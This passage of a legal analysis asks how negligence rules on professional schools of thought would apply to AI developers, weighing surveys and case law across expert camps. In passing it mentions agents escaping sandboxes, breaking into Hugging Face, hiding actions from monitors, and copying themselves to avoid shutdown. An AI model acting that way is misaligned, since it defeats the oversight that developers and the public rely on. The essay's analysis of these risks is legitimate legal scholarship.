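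The AI camps also look small compared with the whole of machine learning. Of the 102,329 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected, about 2.8 per cent were pure safety papers and 2.9 per cent pure ethics papers. Both shares are more than twice that of the eleven surgeons, although this compares papers with people, and most of the other papers had nothing to do with preventing harm. Pure safety and pure ethics papers each make up about 45 per cent of the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics.

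### All machine-learning researchers, or those who work on the hazard?

Suppose a developer's main precaution against a misbehaving agent was the ability to switch it off, and the agent copied itself elsewhere before anyone did so. In Field's survey, 35 per cent of all respondents agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. That would be a "respectable minority" in any state that uses the phrase. But the average answer among the seven or so AI safety researchers was so low that none of them can have agreed. The developer could therefore find plenty of support if the relevant field is machine learning as a whole, but none if it is AI safety research.

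Seven people are too few to prove much, but such a gap would not be surprising, because so many of the other respondents barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain, who says by comparison that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity.

*De Freitas* suggests that a court should listen to the specialists, but in that case they were defending a colleague. Using specialists' views to condemn someone who never claimed to be a specialist is different. A general practitioner need not have a specialist's skill, but must refer a patient whose condition is beyond them. Fordham also cites a 1938 case in which a woman developed an infection after a jeweller pierced her ears, and the court did not expect the jeweller to be as hygienic as a surgeon. In contrast, a Malaysian court in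 1996 held a traditional eye healer liable for operating on a patient's eye, because he had taken on work he was not trained to do.

A small company that adds a chatbot to its website is more like the jeweller, and a court could compare it with ordinary careful developers. A company that trains the most capable agents in the world and sets them hacking exercises has taken on the specialist's work. It would be strange to excuse that company because image recognition researchers would have made the same mistake.

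Specialists choose their field, and people who think AI might take over are more likely to work on preventing it, so if they are polled, they will say the danger is serious. Similarly, Peters cites studies in which cardiologists who carried out invasive procedures recommended them far more often than cardiologists who didn't. Money may explain some of that, but people also tend to believe in what they do. If a court defined the relevant field as "research on AI takeover", it would exclude LeCun because he doesn't believe in takeover, and that definition would decide the case before anyone testified.

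A court could avoid most of this by defining the group by the work that the claimant complains about. Research on takeover attracts people who expect one, but people with all sorts of opinions about the future know how to isolate an agent from the internet. If the claim were about that isolation, the group would include security engineers who have never read about superintelligence, many catastrophic-risk researchers and any optimist who had built a sandbox. For the app that missed the melanoma, the group would be people who test medical software, including those who test it for bias. American courts already make a similar distinction in medicine. According to the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, a doctor's speciality matters most when the case involves techniques specific to it, and less when it involves knowledge that all doctors share.

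The wording of the standard also affects the choice. Peters advised on a new American statement of malpractice law that would define reasonable care as conduct that a doctor's peers regard as competent. If courts used the new wording for AI, an academic who had spent years finding flaws in sandboxes could reasonably claim to be a peer, even if they had never run one for a company.

A narrow group would also be less independent of likely defendants than the spinal surgeons were. Only a few companies run large hacking evaluations with their most capable agents, so many of the people with direct experience work for those companies or are paid to test their models. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, some of the best-qualified members of the reference group would be OpenAI staff. Judges would have to bring in specialists from neighbouring fields, such as people who contain computer viruses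 for study, or let a few competitors set the standard for one another.

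## Would each camp pass the tests for a responsible body?

Once a court has decided whose opinions count, the developer must still show that more than a few sympathetic witnesses support its practice. The cases suggest four tests. Enough people must accept the practice, those people must be in good standing, some of them must follow it, and the group must have weighed its risks sensibly.

Courts don't give all four tests equal weight. Pennsylvania requires a considerable number of supporters under *Jones v. Chidester*, while the English Court of Appeal accepted eleven surgeons as enough in *De Freitas*. The test of whether supporters weighed the risks comes from *Bolitho*, an English case. If courts let developers use the schools-of-thought rules at all, a developer whose supporters passed all four tests should be fairly safe in either place.

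### Must a school of thought have a textbook?

AI safety methods change faster than textbooks can cover them, so a developer may have trouble proving that a practice exists. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania faced a similar problem in *Gala v. Hamilton*, a 1998 case about neck surgery.

Hiren Gala's wife, a pathologist, noticed a lump on his neck in December 1987. It was a schwannoma, a benign tumour on a nerve, but many nerves run through that part of the neck and nobody knew which one it was on. Dr Hamilton, a plastic surgeon, and Dr O'Connor, a neurosurgeon, operated the following March. They chose local anaesthetic, hoping that Gala's responses when they stimulated a nerve would help them identify it. The tumour had surrounded what they took to be a branch of the spinal accessory nerve, and they cut the nerve to get the tumour out. It was the vagus nerve, which controls the vocal cords.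 Gala couldn't speak after the operation. His voice eventually came back, but he sued, saying that he still had a speech impediment and trouble swallowing and coughing.

His expert testified that local anaesthetic had restricted the surgeons' view and led to the injury. The surgeons called two specialists in head and neck surgery. Dr Meyers said that a considerable number of respected doctors removed neck tumours under local anaesthetic in 1988, and that he had done it many times himself. He cited a colleague who had removed hundreds of thyroid tumours that way in India. Dr Keane called the method appropriate. Neither could name a publication that recommended it for a tumour on the vagus nerve, because the literature didn't discuss the choice of anaesthetic.

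The trial judge told the jury about the two-schools doctrine, and the jury found for the surgeons. On appeal, Gala argued that a school of thought needs support from at least a current textbook, a peer-reviewed article or a national association's recommendation.

The majority disagreed. Justice Newman held that expert testimony alone can prove that a considerable number of respected professionals support a treatment. She reasoned that doctors also learn from practice, training and lectures, and that requiring literature would defeat every defendant whose technique nobody had written about. The patient's lawyer can still raise the lack of literature in cross-examination.

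Justice Nigro dissented, and Justice Castille joined him. Nigro thought a school had to be more than "a spontaneous agreement among an ad hoc group of colleagues". Its principles had to have been written down, taught and adopted by others. In his view, the defendant also had to have known of that literature and consulted it before choosing the treatment. Nigro added that neither surgeon had removed a tumour from a vagus nerve before, and that Keane had never used local anaesthetic for such an operation.

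Justice Cappy, who sided with the majority, replied that doctors pass on a great deal by word of mouth, on ward rounds and at conferences. He would probably have accepted Nigro's rule if it had applied to lawyers, among whom "nothing is truly accepted until it is written down".

AI developers publish a lot but withhold many details of how they train and contain their largest models. Under the majority's rule, an engineer who had worked at two companies could testify about how both isolate agents. Nigro's rule would require published evidence of the practice. That seems harsh for surgery but more appealing for AI, because outsiders can't criticise a precaution they have never heard of.

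### Experts who had never used the method

Gala relied on an earlier case, *Tesauro v. Perrige* (1994). In 1984 an oral surgeon, Dr Perrige, took out a woman's damaged molar. When she developed a dry socket, a painful complication, he injected alcohol near the area. Doctors later found that she had muscle spasms from a damaged trigeminal nerve, which runs through the face. Dr Perrige said he had followed a textbook from 1975. One of his two experts cited the same book and a manual from his own training around 1960. Neither expert had treated a dry socket with alcohol or taught students to do it.

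Mrs Tesauro won, and Pennsylvania's Superior Court agreed that the jury did not need to hear about two schools of thought. The majority in *Gala* thought the experts' lack of experience had decided the case, and that the result might have been different if those experts had used the injections themselves. So a Pennsylvania developer could do without literature, but would be unwise to rely on witnesses who had only read about its method.

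How many followers a method has depends a lot on how broadly the court describes it. Keane agreed in cross-examination that the only doctors he knew of who had chosen local anaesthetic for a schwannoma of the vagus nerve were "these world-class surgeons", apparently meaning the defendants. If the method is described that narrowly, it had almost no followers. But the majority also relied on evidence about neck surgery in general, where Hamilton estimated that he used local anaesthetic in about one operation in five.

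A developer would want its practice defined just as broadly, because testing agents in a sandbox has thousands of supporters, while running a hacking test with over a thousand agents and one particular kind of isolation may have none outside the company that did it.

### What surveys of catastrophe count

People usually measure the AI camps by asking how many experts expect a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known attempt, a late 2023 survey in which AI Impacts collected responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question's wording. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

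Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* promptly suggested that the survey was biased towards alarm. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15 per cent of those invited took part, which is not unusual for a survey of this size. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the result, but it is also a reason for a court to give the result less weight, since "very little" included people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject.

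A rival survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked more than 4,000 researchers in 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use. AI Impacts objects that just 4 per cent of the people invited to take part in it responded. But the two surveys' results would be compatible even if both samples were perfect, because a researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about criminals using AI this year.

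Newer figures come from a standing panel of experts who make regular forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, introduced the panel and its 339 members in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

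These figures make it hard to argue that experts in general consider the danger negligible, or that most expect a disaster. They aren't evidence of whether experts have become more or less worried since 2023, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity need not lead to extinction.

Estimates of catastrophic risk do not show a court how many people support a practice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probabilities that well-known people give for catastrophe. Bengio, Hinton and Amodei all fall between 10 and 25 per cent, but Bengio and Amodei build very different kinds of AI. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01 per cent, yet he condemns insecure sandboxes as firmly as anyone.

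The surveys don't even sort people reliably into camps. Among the respondents in 2023 who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts thought five risks were more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic even after mitigation. These included unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm. An AI ethics scholar could easily expect that sort of catastrophe.

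In the 2023 survey, the question closest to precautions was whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Seventy per cent of respondents said yes. The organisers added work on bias to the examples of safety research shown to some respondents, which made no significant difference to the answers. But supporting more research doesn't commit anyone to a particular method. A useful survey for a negligence case would describe a precaution, such as letting test agents use a monitored internet connection, and ask security engineers whether a careful company could rely on that rather than something stronger.

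### Risk optimists

Someone can think a danger is small and still disapprove of a company that ignored it. Many respondents to Field's survey thought people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The respondents from industry, a tiny group, agreed most on average with the first statement and least with the second.

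So an optimist who testifies for a developer has to say that a competent engineer could have left out the precaution. Testimony from LeCun that AI won't take over the world, for example, wouldn't be enough.

Optimists can probably make their strongest case for publishing a model's weights. Companies do it openly, many researchers defend it, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued in print against restricting who can obtain capable models. If someone used a published model to hurt a stranger, the developer could show that others follow the practice and that there are written arguments for it, which would have satisfied even Justice Nigro. Continuing to train models while others call for a pause is also common, but only because most companies do it by default. To defend it, a developer would need witnesses who had considered pausing and thought it unnecessary.

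*Tesauro* creates a further problem, because the best-known optimists do not run the systems most likely to produce these lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor study AI and its effects. LeCun has built AI systems for decades, but his new company is pursuing a different design from the language models behind today's agents. A little-known engineer who runs agents every day and isn't worried about them would help a defendant more. Field's figures suggest that such people exist, but they are unlikely to have published a statement of their views.

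### Catastrophic-risk researchers

People who fear a catastrophe are often better placed to pass this test, because many of them work at the leading companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their recent statements. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

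Someone who runs alignment tests for a living can testify from experience, which Dr Perrige's experts couldn't do. But under McNair's direction in *Bolam*, a responsible body must accept the practice as proper. The claimant's barrister could challenge a witness to explain how they can call a method proper if they think the work it belongs to has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

The witness could answer that the method is the best available, and that less careful companies would build the same systems anyway. Doctors sometimes defend a desperate operation in a similar way, but they can usually point to a patient who will die without it, whereas a company that trains a more capable model has chosen to take the risk. The answer is more persuasive when the claim concerns a narrow practice. A researcher can think both that the industry is heading for disaster and that its procedure for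 keeping test agents off the internet is sound.

Others in the camp, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, say that no existing method is adequate for superintelligence. Under *Bolam*, their condemnation does not defeat a company's defence if another responsible body accepts what the company did. But if nearly everyone who works on a hazard says a safeguard is useless, the company may be unable to find such a body, because it would need a considerable number who say the safeguard works.

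Their warnings are more relevant to foreseeability, though forecasts of extinction help a claimant less than forecasts of accidents that lead to lawsuits. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 70. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A developer whose agent shut down a power station in 2027 would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen such an accident.

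This camp's support would most help a company accused of being too cautious, as with the chatbot that refuses medical and chemical questions. Researchers who have built such refusals into their own models would be defending a practice from experience.

### AI ethics scholars

Two practices that come largely from this camp look settled enough to count. The first is documenting models, for example in model cards, which Gebru and Raji helped to devise. These are short documents that describe what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it works badly. The large developers now publish something similar with most of their models, usually at greater length. The second practice is testing a system separately on different groups of people, since a good average can hide bad results for some of them.

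Documentation will seldom be much of a defence. It shows that a developer knew about a weakness and told people, so a claimant may well ask why the developer didn't fix it.

Testing by group is more promising, because competent auditors disagree about what to compare. Suppose the app that checks moles for melanoma catches 90 per cent of melanomas and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless moles on both pale and dark skin. Suppose also that 200 of every 1,000 suspicious moles on pale skin are melanomas, but only 20 of every 1,000 on dark skin, where the disease is rarer.

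- On pale skin, it correctly flags 180 melanomas and wrongly flags 80 harmless moles, so 69 per cent of its alarms are right.
- On dark skin, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 98, so only 16 per cent are right.

One auditor would pass the app because it misses the same share of melanomas in both groups. Another would object that a biopsy prompted by the app is much more likely to be needless for a patient with dark skin. To make the alarms equally reliable for both groups, the developer would probably have to flag fewer moles on dark skin, and the app would then miss more cancers there. Because melanoma rates differ so much between the groups, no setting of an imperfect app is likely to satisfy both auditors.

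This is a traditional dispute about method. Both approaches have a literature and people who use them, and a court could hear from each side without deciding anything about the future of AI. It could also apply the Bolitho check. In *Penney*, the judges thought a repeat smear test was a small burden if it avoided a missed cancer. An auditor who preferred reliable alarms would have to explain why a biopsy is different from a repeat smear test.

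Scholars such as Bender, who reject these systems altogether, have no practice to offer a developer and would make better witnesses for the patient.

### Has each camp answered the evidence against it?

A judge applying the Bolitho check can't use the events of July 2026 to discredit a decision made in 2025, but those events matter a great deal when assessing anything a developer did afterwards.

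The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for the optimists. LeCun's answer is that people built a bad sandbox. That is coherent and may be right, but it is a reason to build a better sandbox, and it does not support a developer that used weak isolation because it thought agents were harmless.

Relying on an off switch alone now looks much worse, because METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An operator has no reason to switch off an agent that seems to be behaving, so an expert who still defended the switch as a sufficient safeguard would have to explain how the operator would know when to use it. The case would start to resemble *Hucks v Cole*, where the doctor knowingly did not give penicillin.

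Catastrophic-risk researchers have to account for the fact that ordinary engineering has been enough so far. When OpenAI's agents escaped, the company repaired the flaws and resumed training. The researchers reply that a more capable system might not leave time for repairs. This is a reasonable argument about future systems, but a weaker one for imposing the same restrictions on a chatbot that helps people with their tax returns.

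They also have to weigh the harm caution can do, as the health authority's experts in *Bolitho* did with intubation. Researchers who want a chatbot to refuse medical questions need to consider the people who won't get an answer, as well as the attack they hope to prevent. Those who would ban superintelligence have a simpler calculation, because they believe it would certainly kill everyone and no benefit could outweigh that. Their reasoning is logical if the premise is true, but a judge in England could treat the premise as a question of fact.

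The incidents hardly affect an ethics scholar who checks medical apps for bias. They are more of a problem for one who treats warnings about dangerous agents as marketing. That scholar could reply, much as LeCun does, that a program needs no intelligence to do damage and that careless companies connected these programs to the internet, but this reply also supports isolating the programs better. Bender and Muldowney would have trouble with the Bolitho check because they refuse to look for a responsible way of using AI, and a court would expect them to give some weight to the benefits for patients and other users.

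### Should judges defer because the science is unsettled?

A developer whose experts were struggling with these questions might argue that judges should be slow to reject eminent people in such a young science. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's caution in *Bolitho* gives this some support. A New Jersey court protected doctors on both sides of a dispute "still being fought in the halls of medical schools and lectures", a phrase that *Panacea or Pandora's Box* quotes from a 1964 case. The same article argues that tests based on the number of supporters are unfair to experimental treatments, and prefers the approach of the Texas judges, who wanted doctors to be free to experiment so that medicine could improve.

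But an experimental treatment is at least meant to help the patient who takes the risk, whereas an AI company's experiments may injure a stranger. Deference would also protect a developer that followed either LeCun or Bengio, since the judge couldn't reject either view, and the injured person would bear the loss because the experts were uncertain.

Eminence in AI is also poor evidence of skill at prediction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that experts often gave such different answers that few of them can have been close to the truth. It also cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers put the question. Nobody has learned from experience how to estimate the chance of human extinction, whereas an engineer who has built forty sandboxes has found out which ones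 leaked.

A sensible judge would probably defer to the engineer about sandboxes and to the auditor about testing apps on different skin tones, but would want reasons from anyone who offered a probability of AI catastrophe. The most famous people in the debate would therefore have less authority in court than some of their junior colleagues.

No court has yet applied these tests to an AI camp, so the entries in the table are predictions. Confidence in each one depends on how much evidence there is about the camp and how clear the cases are.

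| Test | Risk optimists | Catastrophic-risk researchers | AI ethics scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough adherents | Probably for publishing weights; unknown for leaving out most other precautions (low confidence) | Probably for isolating and monitoring agents; doubtful for a long pause by one company (moderate confidence) | Probably for documentation and testing by group (moderate confidence) |
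| Good standing | Yes (high confidence) | Yes (high confidence) | Yes (high confidence) |
| A practice that members follow | Yes for publishing weights; otherwise mostly general engineering that the other camps also accept (moderate confidence) | Yes for testing and containing current models; no for making superintelligence safe (high confidence) | Yes for documentation and testing by group; no for those who reject the systems altogether (moderate confidence) |
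| Defensible weighing of risks | Yes for relying on several ordinary safeguards; probably not for relying on an off switch alone after the incidents of 2026 (moderate confidence) | Yes for containing agents; uncertain for broad refusals that deny people useful help (moderate confidence) | Yes for testing by group, if the auditor can justify the comparison chosen; doubtful for blanket rejection (moderate confidence) |
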